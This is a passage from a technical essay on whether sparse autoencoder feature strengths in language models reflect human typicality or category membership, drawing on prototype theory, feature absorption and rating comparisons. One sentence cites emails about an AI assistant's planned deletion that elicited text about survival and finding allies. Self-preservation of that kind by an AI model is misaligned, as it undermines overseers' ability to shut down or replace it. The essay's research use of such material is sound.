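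Hampton objects that this works for height only because height already puts men in order. People do respect such orderings. He and two colleagues found only eight violations in nearly 6,000 trials with pairs of shades between blue and purple. But tomatoes, avocados, pumpkins and olives have no comparable order as fruit, except perhaps their similarity to typical fruit, and the account of membership would then depend on the similarity it was meant to avoid. Hampton's own explanation of the contradiction is that a person applies a single threshold on any one occasion, and the tomato cannot be both above and below it.

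Combined concepts are a harder test for prototypes. Hampton (2017) sets out the objection in *Compositionality and Concepts*, noting that a goldfish or a guppy is an excellent pet fish. But a goldfish is a poor example of a pet compared with a dog, and of a fish compared with a trout. Under the fuzzy rule, it could not be a better pet fish than it is a fish. Laurence and Margolis illustrate the same problem with an apple that scores 0.8 as an example of something striped but only 0.3 as an example of an apple. Under that rule, it scores at most 0.3 as a striped apple, even if it is a perfect one. Kamp and Partee acknowledge that replacing fuzzy logic with supervaluation does not remove this difficulty.

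The difficulty disappears if the numbers measure membership alone, since a goldfish is fully a pet, fully a fish and fully a pet fish. This is a strong reason to distinguish membership from typicality. Hampton replies that people build a new prototype for the combination and settle conflicts between its parts. Pet fish live at home, like pets, but are cold and slimy, like fish. This explains why people rate a goldfish as a highly typical pet fish, but it also means that the rating can't be calculated from the goldfish's typicality as a pet and as a fish.

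A single scale fits typicality and membership better in some categories than in others. Hampton reanalysed 482 of McCloskey and Glucksberg's items, in 17 categories, and found a correlation of 0.89 between an item's average typicality and the share of people who said it belonged to the category. With the proportions transformed to suit the model, the correlation for borderline items was 0.98 for birds but only 0.68 for fish. Fewer people classed whales, porpoises and seals as fish than their typicality predicted, while more people classed tomatoes and olives as fruit.

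To find out why, Hampton asked 20 other students about the items. Some of the misfits were unfamiliar, which lowers typicality ratings without ruling out membership. For others, such as the whale, people seemed to rely more on appearance when judging typicality and more on technical knowledge when judging membership. Hampton suggests that people who are asked about typicality assume the item is already a member. If asked how typical Sydney is as an American city, they would compare it with other American cities and ignore that it is in Australia. He calls this idea speculative, but it would explain why one set of weights does not fit both judgments perfectly.

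### Four readings of activation strength

Training does not tie activation strength to any human concept, so it could be read as typicality, membership, confidence or intensity. The table shows what each reading would predict for three features, labelled "birds", "fruit" and "emotion words", in sentences that are otherwise as similar as possible.

| Reading | Robin ("birds") | Penguin ("birds") | Bat ("birds") | Tomato ("fruit") | Annoyed, angry, furious ("emotion words") |
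|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | High | Lower than the robin | Above zero, perhaps above the penguin | Low | Follows people's ratings, with no need to rise |
| Membership | Full | Same as the robin, or slightly lower if membership is graded | Zero | Intermediate if membership is graded, otherwise full or zero | Equal |
| Confidence | High | High | Near zero | Middling | High and about equal |
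| Intensity | Depends on how much the text is about birds | Same as the robin in a matching sentence | Near zero if there is no other mention of birds | Depends on how much the text is about fruit | Rises from "annoyed" to "furious" |

Comparing robin with penguin is the best way to distinguish typicality from membership. The emotion words can test for intensity, but only if the feature is for emotion words in general. If it were for anger, "furious" might be the best example as well as the most intense, just as the highest note on a piano is the best example of a high note. Stronger activation could then reflect either typicality or intensity.

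Membership and confidence make nearly the same predictions, but ambiguous words can help separate them. "Crane" can refer to a bird or a machine. If strength reflects confidence, the "birds" feature should respond moderately to "crane" when the sentence leaves both meanings open, and more strongly when the sentence has already mentioned feathers. If the crane is a bird in both sentences, its degree of membership is the same. In a language model that reads from left to right, the clarifying words have to come before "crane" to affect the activation there.

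Goldfish can also help test whether activation strength reflects typicality or membership. If it reflects typicality, a goldfish should activate a "pets" feature less strongly than a dog does and a "fish" feature less strongly than a trout does. If it reflects membership, the goldfish should activate the "pets" feature as strongly as the dog and the "fish" feature as strongly as the trout.

A feature's activation could reflect more than one of these gradients. Whether the feature is active could reflect membership, while its strength reflects typicality. This would resemble Hampton's model, but with a sharp boundary instead of a borderline region. The strength could also reflect none of the four.

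A high correlation with human typicality ratings would not show that a feature's strength tracks typicality, either. If a feature's strength on each item equalled the share of people who call that item a member, it would correlate with typicality at 0.89 across Hampton's 482 items, even though it would not distinguish between items that everyone accepts. Part of that correlation, as with Rosch and Mervis's, comes from the wide range of items in the list. A fair test of typicality has to compare clear members with one another.

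### Why no single cut-off recovers membership

Researchers often treat a feature as a detector by choosing a cut-off and counting every input above it as a case of the concept. In the earlier example, a cut-off of 1 kept the robin (9) and the penguin (3) and removed the bat. But if activation strength tracks typicality, the bat might score 4, above the penguin, which it also outranked on the six bird attributes. Any cut-off low enough to include the penguin would then include the bat.

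Rescaling the strengths by taking logarithms, dividing by the feature's maximum or converting to deciles never moves the penguin above the bat. The threshold model has the same limitation because its membership function never falls as similarity increases. The model can give a penguin and a robin the same membership, but it cannot count a penguin as a member while excluding a bat that is more similar to the prototype.

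The distinction between typicality and membership matters more for some categories than for others. In Hampton's data, the proportion of yes answers rises smoothly with typicality for birds, which suggests that a single typicality cut-off would misclassify few items. For fish, items rated between 5 and 6 for typicality on a ten-point scale received anywhere from 20 to 90 per cent yes answers, so a cut-off in that range would group together items that people classify very differently.

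A second feature could provide the missing information. If a "mammals" feature were active on the bat and inactive on the penguin, a rule requiring "birds" to be active and "mammals" to be inactive would classify both correctly. Without such a rule, any threshold on the "birds" feature will either include the bat or exclude the penguin, whether a researcher sets the threshold or a JumpReLU feature learns it.

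## Whether the strongest activation marks a typical case or an extreme one

The most typical birds may not be the inputs that activate a "birds" feature most strongly, as they would be if activation strength tracked typicality. The encoder measures how far the model's internal state extends in the feature's direction, and a state can always extend further. Similarity to a prototype, as psychologists usually model it, is highest at the prototype and falls off on every side. An input that goes well past the typical bird in the feature's direction would therefore activate the feature more strongly than a robin does, while resembling the typical bird less.

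### Projection and similarity

A feature's pre-activation is the value the encoder computes before applying ReLU. If the feature's weights form a vector of length 1, the pre-activation is the projection of the state onto that vector, plus the offset. The projection measures how far the state extends in the vector's direction and is unaffected by any component at right angles to it.

In an invented model whose internal state has only two numbers, the "birds" feature has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and an offset of −1. The average bird and the robin are both at (2, 1), where the activation is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 − 1 = 1.2. An item's similarity to the prototype can be measured as e^(−D), where D is its distance from the average bird. This equals 1 at the average bird and shrinks towards zero with distance. The penguin, at (1, 0.5), is about 1.12 away, so its similarity is 0.33.

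| Item | State | Activation | Similarity to the average bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | (2, 1) | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Penguin | (1, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Bat | (1.5, 0.2) | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Extreme bird | (4, 3) | 4.0 | 0.06 |

The most extreme bird ranks highest by activation but lowest by similarity to the prototype. In a language model, the extreme case could be a sentence full of references to feathers, nests and birdsong, or a list of species from a field guide, rather than a particular bird.

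The other three items fall in the same order on both measures: robin, bat, penguin. A test that used only ordinary animals could therefore find a perfect rank correlation between activation and similarity without showing which measure the feature follows. To distinguish them, the test would need some items that lie beyond the average bird. The bat also scores higher than the penguin on both measures, so replacing projection with similarity would not help anyone find a cut-off that includes penguins and excludes bats.

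Projection also ignores differences at right angles to the feature's direction, so two inputs can activate a feature equally even if they have little else in common. A state at (0.8, 2.6) differs from the robin only in this way, so it has the same activation, 1.2. But it is 2 units away from the average bird, and its similarity to that average is 0.14.

This geometry makes it easy for extreme cases to have the highest projection, but does not guarantee it, because it constrains only the last step of the computation. The earlier layers of a language model are not linear, and they could arrange the states so that robins lie further along the "birds" direction than anything else. If a state encodes only an animal's size, for example, no projection can be highest for medium-sized animals. But if an earlier layer has computed how close the animal is to medium size, that closeness can have its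 own direction, and the most average-sized animal will have the highest projection along it.

### Categories with an extreme at their centre

Whether an extreme bird is also atypical depends on how people judge the category. In most similarity-space models, including a well-known model of face recognition, an item is typical if its value on each dimension is close to the values of most other items, and atypical if it has an extreme value on one or more dimensions (Kantner and Tanaka, 2012).

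People put together what the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou calls ad hoc categories to serve a goal, such as "things to save in a fire" or "foods to eat on a diet". The members can be quite dissimilar. Children, pets and family heirlooms, for example, form a category only because people would save them in a fire (Barsalou, 2026, *Ad Hoc Categories*). People still rate some members as more typical than others, as clearly as they do for birds. In 1985 Barsalou found that these ratings follow an ideal, such as zero calories for diet foods, and that family resemblance does not predict them. The ideal can be rare or absent among the members, as zero calories is among diet foods.

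For common categories, family resemblance was the better predictor of typicality in the 1985 study, but ideals also predicted it. People's typicality ratings for vegetables reflected both how nutritious each vegetable was and how much it resembled the others. Barsalou reports that in later studies, ideals influenced typicality in every kind of category examined, including personality traits and consumer products.

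Voorspoels, Vanpaemel and Storms (2010), in *Ideal representations in a similarity space*, turned this contrast into a test that bears directly on SAE features, because their model of an ideal is a projection. They used people's judgments of similarity to place the members of each category in a space, and then compared three formulas for an item's typicality T:

- Ideal: T = (x · v) / ‖v‖, which is how far the item's position x extends in an ideal direction v.
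- Prototype: T = e^(−D), where D is the distance to the average of the category's members.
- Exemplars: T is the sum of e^(−D) over the distances to all the individual members.

The first formula is the one an SAE encoder uses, apart from the offset and the ReLU. The other two used distances that could weight some dimensions more than others. Since a flexible formula can fit almost anything, Voorspoels and colleagues compared the formulas by their average fit over all possible settings instead of their best fit.

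They tested ten ad hoc categories, nine of which gave consistent results however many dimensions the space had. Projection did best in seven of those nine, the exceptions being weapons for hunting and things used to bake an apple pie. Nine of the 11 common categories also gave consistent results, and the exemplar formula did best in eight, including mammals, fish, clothes and tools. Among the common categories, projection was clearly best only for birds, and the prototype formula was not clearly best for any.

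A measure that gives extreme cases higher scores thus fits people's ratings of birds better than one based on closeness to other birds. This weakly supports reading the activation of a "birds" feature as typicality. It counts against reading a "mammals" or "tools" feature the same way, and it suggests that birds are an unusually favourable example.

The spaces for the common categories had only four to eight dimensions. A language model's state has thousands, and a space that large contains a direction for almost any ordering of 30 birds. Finding a direction that ranks birds as people do would therefore be weak evidence. An SAE feature that ranked them this way would be stronger evidence, because SAE training uses no typicality ratings.

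Extremes can seem typical partly because people often learn a category by contrasting it with a neighbour. They may then think of it as a caricature, which exaggerates whatever sets it apart. Eef Ameel and Gert Storms reported in 2006 that such caricatures can predict typicality in everyday categories better than averages do. Tyler Davis and Bradley Love reported in 2010 that people who learn a category against a competing one remember it as more extreme than it was. Goldstone, Steyvers and Rogosky, in *Conceptual interrelatedness and caricatures*, call concepts interrelated to the extent that each influences how people characterise the others. Caricatures are more likely for interrelated concepts than for isolated ones.

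Suppose that the average fish in the invented example lies at (0, −0.5). The feature's direction, (0.8, 0.6), then points from the average fish to the average bird. If the two groups form round clusters of equal spread, this is also the direction that separates them best. The extreme bird is more than twice as far from the average fish as the robin is, so it is harder to mistake for a fish, but the robin is a better guide to what birds are usually like. A feature whose direction reflects this kind of contrast would activate most strongly on caricatures, which people may or may not consider the best examples.

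### A theory in which typical items get the largest response

The best theoretical argument for reading strength as typicality comes from much simpler networks. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analyse a network that learns which properties belong to which items, for instance that a canary can fly. It computes

ŷ = W₂W₁x

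Here x identifies the item, ŷ is the list of predicted properties, and W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights on either side of a hidden layer. The network has no ReLU or other nonlinear step. The derivation runs as follows:

1. After each example, training changes both tables slightly to reduce the squared error of the prediction. If learning is slow, the changes depend only on averages over all the examples, and in particular on the correlations between items and properties.
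2. A standard method, singular value decomposition, splits the table of correlations into modes: Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … Each mode pairs a pattern over items, v, with a pattern over properties, u, and s measures how strong the mode is. If the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one mode contrasts animals with plants and a weaker one contrasts the bird with the fish.
3. If the weights start out small and random, the network learns each mode separately. The mode's strength in the network rises along an S-shaped curve from almost nothing to s, and stronger modes rise earlier.
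4. After learning, the hidden layer contains an axis for each mode. Item i lies on that axis at √s × vᵢ, where vᵢ is its entry in the pattern v. The mode contributes uₘ × s × vᵢ to the network's prediction that item i has property m.

Saxe and colleagues define an item's typicality for a given distinction as vᵢ, its position on the axis for that distinction. On the axis that contrasts birds with fish, typical birds lie at one end, typical fish at the other, and a rose near the middle. An item with a larger vᵢ produces a larger response for every property in the mode. If people answer faster when the response is larger, they will confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is, as Rosch found.

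The argument also supplies a reason to call vᵢ typicality. With P items, it equals a weighted sum of the item's properties:

vᵢ = (1/Ps) × sum of uₘ over every property m that item i has

Rosch and Mervis's family-resemblance score has the same form, but their weights are counts of how many members have each attribute. In the network, an attribute's weight is a sum over the items that have it, with typical items counting for more. An item's typicality in turn depends on the attribute weights, and the decomposition finds values for both that satisfy the two conditions at once.

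The earlier table of five birds and six attributes shows the difference. Singing and swimming both have a weight of 2 there, but if Saxe and colleagues' network learned only that table, singing would count about four times as much as swimming in its strongest mode, because the robin and the sparrow sing while the duck and the penguin swim. The table below compares the resulting scores, scaled so that the robin's stays at 11.

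| Bird | Family-resemblance score | Score from the strongest mode |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | 11 | 11 |
| Sparrow | 11 | 11 |
| Eagle | 9 | 7.4 |
| Duck | 6 | 4.0 |
| Penguin | 4 | 1.5 |

The order is the same, but the gaps are wider. So a network given no typicality ratings can develop an internal axis that orders birds roughly as people would.

What this proves about SAE features is limited, partly because the link between typicality and response size follows from how Saxe and colleagues define typicality. In their theory, the items at the far end of an axis are by definition the most typical. An imaginary bird with all six attributes would score 12.5, higher than the robin, and would also beat the robin 15 to 11 on Rosch and Mervis's count. Both formulas are projections, so an item can score higher simply by having more attributes. The items that Rosch and Mervis studied had about equally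 many attributes, so none scored higher for that reason.

The second limit is that the derivation assumes a linear network, small initial weights, slow learning and uncorrelated inputs, so the input for "robin" does not resemble the input for "sparrow". A language model is nonlinear, and its state for a word depends on the words before it. The theory's axes are also at right angles to one another, but an SAE's feature directions can't all be, because there are many more features than the state has dimensions. Saxe and colleagues give a good reason to look for typicality in activation strengths, but they do not predict that any particular SAE feature will show it.

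### Texts that beat the strongest natural example

If typical cases set the upper limit of a feature's strength, it should be hard to write a text that activates the feature more strongly than any text in a large corpus. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested a similar prediction in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*. They trained a language model to read a direction and write text that pushes the state of the original model, Qwen3.6-27B, in that direction. The reward was the cosine between the direction and the state at the best-matching token. A cosine measures how closely two directions agree and has a maximum of 1.

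They then took 512 features from an SAE with about 131,000 and had the trained model write eight texts for each. For comparison, they found each feature's strongest activation in 10 million tokens of ordinary web text. The best of the eight texts exceeded that activation for 31 per cent of the features, reached at least half of it for 78 per cent, and activated the feature at all for 89 per cent.

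For nearly a third of these features, then, the top-activating example was only the strongest in the corpus, and a larger corpus would probably have contained a stronger one. This fits the picture of a projection that keeps growing. The remaining features are harder to interpret. They may have a ceiling, or the model that wrote the generated texts may not have been good enough to produce a stronger example.

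Nobody rated the generated texts for typicality, but another result suggests that they are not representative. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model write labels from the generated texts and tested the labels on ordinary text. These labels covered only 38 per cent of the extracts that activated the feature, compared with 71 per cent for labels based on corpus extracts, though the labels from generated texts were better at excluding extracts that did not activate it. De Schamphelaere and colleagues attribute the lower coverage to the generated texts' lack of variety. Coverage was still lower than for the corpus-based labels when the texts were chosen for variety instead of strength.

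### The state's length, its context and its other contents

A feature can also respond more strongly to one input than to another for reasons that have little to do with the concept in its label. One is the length of the state. De Schamphelaere and colleagues write the activation as

activation = ReLU(cos θ × ‖w‖ × ‖x‖ + b)

where w is the feature's row of encoder weights, x is the state, θ is the angle between them, ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are their lengths, and b is the offset. A state can therefore activate a feature strongly because it points in nearly the right direction or because it is long.

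In the invented example, the penguin's state is half of the robin's, so both point the same way and have a cosine of 0.98 with the feature's direction. Their activations, 1.2 for the robin and 0.1 for the penguin, differ only because the robin's state is longer. The bat has a cosine of only 0.87, but its activation is higher than the penguin's because its state is longer. If a researcher divided every state by its length, the robin and the penguin would tie and the bat would come below both, which matches how people classify them.

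Equal lengths would also remove much of the conflict between projection and similarity. For two states x and p of length 1,

‖x − p‖² = 2 − 2(x · p)

so the state with the largest projection onto p is also the one nearest to p. Extremes can then outrank typical cases only if the feature's direction differs from the direction of the average member. It does in the example, where the extreme bird has a cosine of 1.00. But the robin is only 0.02 behind, and the gap had been 1.2 against 4.0.

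Context also affects a feature's activation, because a language model's state at a token carries information from earlier in the text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues give an example from a set of emails about the planned deletion of an AI assistant. One email has a time stamp that ends in 15:18:45. When they passed the state at the first colon to their text-writing model, it wrote about imminent deletion and survival. When they passed the state at the second colon, it wrote about finding trustworthy allies. A colon has none of this meaning by itself. In the same way, a "birds" feature could respond differently to the word "robin" in two places, and the difference would come from the context rather than from anything about robins.

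Position affects some features directly. The text-writing model failed to activate 29 per cent of features related to lists and tables, compared with 0.1 per cent of topic features. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that the direction of a list or table feature does not alone specify the context needed to activate it. Such a feature may activate most strongly on the third item of a list, and it is hard to see what would count as a typical case.

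Researchers often score a whole text by the highest activation at any of its tokens. In a left-to-right model, adding words to the end of a text can raise this maximum but cannot lower it, so longer texts have an advantage. A fair comparison of the robin with the penguin would use the activations at the same position in two matching sentences.

Overlap between directions has a similar effect. Suppose the invented model represents flight with the direction (1, 0), and a sentence about a penguin on board an aeroplane adds one unit of it to the penguin's state. The state moves from (1, 0.5) to (2, 0.5), and the "birds" activation rises from 0.1 to 0.9, although the penguin is no more typical a bird. The overlap is exaggerated here because the model has only two dimensions, and an encoder can learn weights that cancel some of its effect. With many active features, however, small overlaps can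 add up.

### Shrinkage and competition

The design of the SAE changes activation strengths too. The shrinkage that comes from the original penalty is easiest to calculate for a state that contains an amount t of one feature's direction and nothing else. The best strength z is the one that minimises

(t − z)² + λz

The minimum is at z = t − λ/2, or at zero if t is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, an amount of 1.2 becomes a strength of 1.0, and an amount of 0.1 becomes zero. A real encoder uses the same weights for every input, so it can only approximate this solution, but the penalty still pushes it in that direction. Shrinkage preserves the order of the surviving items but distorts their ratios. It also removes the weakest cases, which for a "birds" feature might include penguins.

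TopK SAEs avoid this shrinkage, but they keep only a fixed number of the strongest activations. The SAEs in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), for example, keep between 32 and 128 features per text. Such an SAE may therefore keep a weak "birds" activation on a penguin in a plain sentence but drop it in a complicated one, where more features activate strongly.

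### Feature absorption

The influences described so far mostly affect weak activations, but feature absorption can keep a feature from activating on one of its clearest cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered it in *A is for Absorption* while studying features for the first letters of words. One SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B had a feature that activated on most words beginning with S but not on "short". The language model still encoded the first letter of "short", but a different feature, which activated on variants of that word, represented this information instead.

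Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in two steps. First, they set the "short" feature to zero, which reduced the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature did. Then they removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature's direction and repeated the test, and the effect disappeared. The direction had contained only about a fifth as much of "starts with S" as the main feature's direction did, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the usual amount.

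Absorption saves activation. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. Whenever f₂ is present, so is f₁. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs with a parameter δ between 0 and 1, which measures how much of f₁ the specific feature has absorbed:

- The general feature has encoder weights f₁ − δf₂ and decoder direction f₁.
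- The specific feature has encoder weights f₂ and decoder direction f₂ + δf₁.

On the word "short", the state is f₁ + f₂. The general feature activates at strength 1 − δ and the specific feature at strength 1, so the reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂. This is exact for every δ, but the total activation is 2 − δ, so the penalty is lowest when δ is 1 and the general feature does not activate.

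The same reasoning applies to a "birds" feature and a "robin" feature. If the dictionary has a feature for robins, the sparsity penalty can be lower when the "birds" feature stays inactive on them. The reduction is proportional to how often the specific feature occurs, so absorption is more likely for common birds than for rare ones. Common birds are also more likely to have their own features. Many of them are typical, so absorption may remove the cases that people would rate as most typical and leave "birds" active on penguins. This is an inference from the mathematics, since Chanin and colleagues studied spelling.

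Absorption can also be partial. In a small simulation where the general feature's true amount varied slightly from case to case, its learned strength was 1.00 when it occurred alone. When the specific feature was also present, the strength fell to 0.22 for the same true amount, and to zero for a true amount of 0.75. A researcher who saw the 0.22 might mistake a clear case for a borderline one.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds released by other researchers. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature dominates. They concluded that adjusting dictionary size or the number of active features would not be enough to solve the problem.

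Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. In the smallest SAE, one feature for the prefix "a" covered 96 per cent of cases beginning "ab" and 88 per cent of those beginning "ap". With 2,048 features, the SAE had separate features for "ab" and "ap", and the general feature covered only 24 per cent of the "ab" cases and 34 per cent of the "ap" cases. In still larger SAEs, a good general feature returned. The loss disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the small SAEs use as many active features as the largest ones, so they suspect that too tight a limit on active features is the main cause.

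The two studies used different kinds of model, and Peng and colleagues tested a larger dictionary than Chanin and colleagues did. They also measured how well the best single feature performed overall, which can be high even if a few exceptions like "short" remain. But even if larger dictionaries do recover general features, another result from Peng and colleagues shows that the strengths of those features may still be arbitrary. Suppose that a general feature with strength z₁ and direction a₁ is active whenever a specific feature with strength z₂ and direction a₂ is. For any number λ,

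z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

The two sides describe the same state but give the general feature different strengths. Peng and colleagues allow λ to be zero or positive, and both features are then active on the same inputs as before. Negative values of λ correspond to absorption, with δ = −λ.

Suppose the state for a robin contains one unit of "birds" and one unit of "robin", and the state for a penguin contains one unit of "birds". Each row of the table describes an SAE that reconstructs both states perfectly.

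| λ | "birds" on the robin | "birds" on the penguin | "robin" on the robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The robin produces a stronger activation than the penguin in the first SAE, an equal one in the second and a weaker one in the other two, although the language model's states are the same in all four. A researcher who found the first pattern could easily mistake it for a typicality effect, and one who found the third might conclude that the feature responds more strongly to unusual birds.

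The total amount of the "birds" direction in the reconstruction does not depend on λ. In the first SAE, the "birds" feature contributes 1.5 units on the robin and the "robin" feature contributes −0.5, for a total of 1. In the last SAE, the "birds" feature contributes nothing and the "robin" feature contributes 1. It is therefore safer to compare the robin with the penguin by adding up all the active features' contributions to the "birds" direction than by using the strength of the "birds" feature alone.

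## Tests of feature activations against human typicality ratings

Most comparisons of language models with human typicality ratings have used dense representations instead of SAE features. A dense representation is the model's internal state, a list of numbers that are nearly all nonzero. If these states contained no information about typicality, an SAE trained on them could not recover any.

Heyman and Heyman (2019) made an early comparison using word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. They found that its correlation with human ratings averaged only 0.29 across 16 categories. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) tested 19 newer models, including GPT-2, against Rosch's 1975 ratings. According to *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (2024), the correlations varied from model to model.

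### Similarity to the category's name

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They digitised the ratings from Rosch's 1973 and 1975 studies and from McCloskey and Glucksberg's, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, and tested more than 40 models.

Shani and colleagues first checked whether the models separate one category from another. They used an algorithm to sort the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They then scored how well the clusters matched the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect match. At each model's best layer, the score averaged about 0.55, so the models broadly group birds with birds and furniture with furniture.

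To test typicality, they computed the cosine between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and then the rank correlation between these cosines and the human ratings. They did this at the input layer, where each token has a fixed vector, and at the layer that had produced the best clusters, after the model had read the word in a short sentence such as "This is a robin." The table gives the results for five models.

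| Model | Layer | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | Input | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| | Best clusters | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| BERT large | Input | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| | Best clusters | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | Input | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| | Best clusters | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
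| Phi-2 | Input | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| | Best clusters | 0.33 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| Word2vec | Only one | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

BERT is an encoder, which uses the words on both sides of each token, and the CLIP text encoder comes from a model that matches captions to images. Llama 3 and Phi-2 are decoders, which predict each token from the ones before it. Most decoders scored below 0.15 at the input layer, regardless of size. BERT's best score, 0.38, comes from the smallest set of items.

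Shani and colleagues conclude that the layers that separate categories best do worse on typicality. This pattern is clear in BERT and CLIP but weaker among decoders. On the 552 items from 1975, 13 of the 24 decoders with results for both layers had a higher correlation at the clustering layer than at the input layer, though none of the 24 exceeded 0.19 at the clustering layer.

### Whether cosine to a category word is a fair measure

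Noise in the human ratings cannot explain such low correlations, since Rosch's averages were very stable. The measure is a more likely cause, because a cosine reflects everything about how two words are used, and much of that is irrelevant to typicality. "Cardinal", for example, might have a low cosine with "bird" because it is also a rank in the Catholic Church. Shani and colleagues found that half of their words have no more than two dictionary senses, and they doubt that ambiguity affects the overall result, but it could still change how individual birds rank.

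Shani and colleagues use the same sentence template for category names as for items, which also causes problems. The template works for "This is a bird" but produces the ungrammatical "This is a furniture".

Words that are split into several tokens could also add noise to the order of items within a category. At the input layer, the vector for such a word is the average of the vectors for its tokens. If a model splits "parsnip" into "par", "sn" and "ip", that average may have little to do with vegetables. The items average between 1.65 and 2.35 tokens, depending on the model. Token splitting does not explain why BERT does better than the Gemma models, since the items average 1.65 tokens in both.

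Shani and colleagues also seem to have computed each correlation over a whole dataset at once. In their results for the dataset of 48 items, a correlation of 0.301 is statistically significant and one of 0.280 is not, which fits the threshold of about 0.28 or 0.29 for 48 items. Pooling the items can hide a good match within each category. Suppose that the robin, duck and penguin have cosines of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 with "bird", and that the chair, lamp and rug have cosines of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with "furniture". If people rank the items from most to least typical as robin, chair, duck, lamp, penguin and rug, the cosines match their order within each category, but the pooled correlation is only 0.71.

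### Overlap between sets of active features

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the comparison with SAE features and computed a separate correlation for each category. They used the same ratings and kind of sentence. They tested five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, along with GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The SAEs had between about 16,000 and 262,000 features.

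For each word, they listed every feature with an activation above zero on any of the word's tokens. They then measured the similarity of two words by the Jaccard index of their lists, A and B:

J(A, B) = (number of features on both lists) / (number of features on at least one list)

If "robin" and "bird" each activate 80 features and share 20 of them, the index is 20/140, or about 0.14. Bolik and colleagues ranked the members of each category by this index and compared the result with the human typicality ranking.

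They had some reason to expect such lists to be meaningful. When they trained SAEs on artificial states built from known directions, the features active on a mixture of two directions were mostly those active on either direction alone. In ordinary text, extracts that activated similar sets of features were often about the same subject, such as political conferences.

Correlations between feature activations and human typicality ratings fluctuated around zero for most categories. They were weak across models, layers and types of SAE, although they were stronger for crimes than for the other categories. Cosines between the dense states did not match the human ratings well either, even with a separate correlation for each category.

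The overlap between feature sets correlated with the cosine between dense states at the same layer. In some models, it also recovered category boundaries about as well as the dense states did. The best adjusted mutual information for the smallest Gemma model was 0.46 with SAE features and 0.47 with dense states. The SAE features did slightly better than the dense states in the three largest Gemma models and much worse in Llama 3.1 8B, where they scored 0.30 and the dense states scored 0.43.

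These results do not show whether activation strength tracks typicality, because Bolik and colleagues treated each feature as either on or off. A "birds" feature that activated at 9 on "robin" and 3 on "penguin" would count the same for both.

They also compared whole sets of features, so the feature for the category itself had very little influence. If the "birds" feature stopped responding to "robin" in the example above, the index would fall only from 0.143 (20/140) to 0.136 (19/140). The other features, which might respond to spelling, grammar or the start of a sentence, would largely determine the order.

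The index can also penalise long names. Because a word's list combines the features from all its tokens, a three-token bird name might activate 200 features. Even if it shared 30 of them with "bird", more than "robin" does, its index would be 30/250, or 0.12, lower than that of "robin".

### Features that adjectives switch off

Bolik and colleagues then tested how stable these sets are when the wording changes. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if features worked like a list of properties, the ones active on "shovel" would remain active in "yellow shovel", and some features for yellow would join them. Bolik and colleagues built 200 sequences of phrases, adding up to five adjectives to a noun one at a time. They always recorded the features on the noun's own tokens and calculated the loss as

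loss = (features active on the noun alone but not after the adjectives) / (features active on the noun alone)

Adding adjectives to a noun typically switched off between 20 and 60 per cent of the noun's features. This share increased with the number of adjectives, although the first adjective usually had the largest effect. It also tended to be larger in deeper layers, where a single adjective switched off about half of the features.

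Some of the features that switched off could respond to a noun directly after "a" rather than to shovels. Any adjective would affect those features, so the experiment does not show that the model represents a yellow shovel as less of a shovel.

Bolik and colleagues also examined the pre-activations of lost features that had been active at an earlier layer. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80 per cent of these had a pre-activation close to zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative. In Mistral 7B, almost all were clearly negative. A feature near its threshold can switch on or off after a small change in the state, and an on-or-off measure counts switching off as a complete loss. But the final values do not show how strong the features were before the adjective, so some that ended near zero may have fallen a long way.

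Absorption could cause some of the losses, for example if a feature for yellow tools replaced one for shovels. It is probably not the main cause, because the Gemma SAEs, whose training method is meant to reduce absorption, had similar losses to the other SAEs. Interference between overlapping directions does not fully explain the losses either. When Bolik and colleagues added random feature directions to a noun's state, some of the noun's features switched off, but these losses followed a different pattern across layers from those caused by real adjectives.

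Whatever the cause, if a robin activates a "birds" feature more strongly than a penguin in one sentence, the order could change in another.

### Single directions that follow a graded scale

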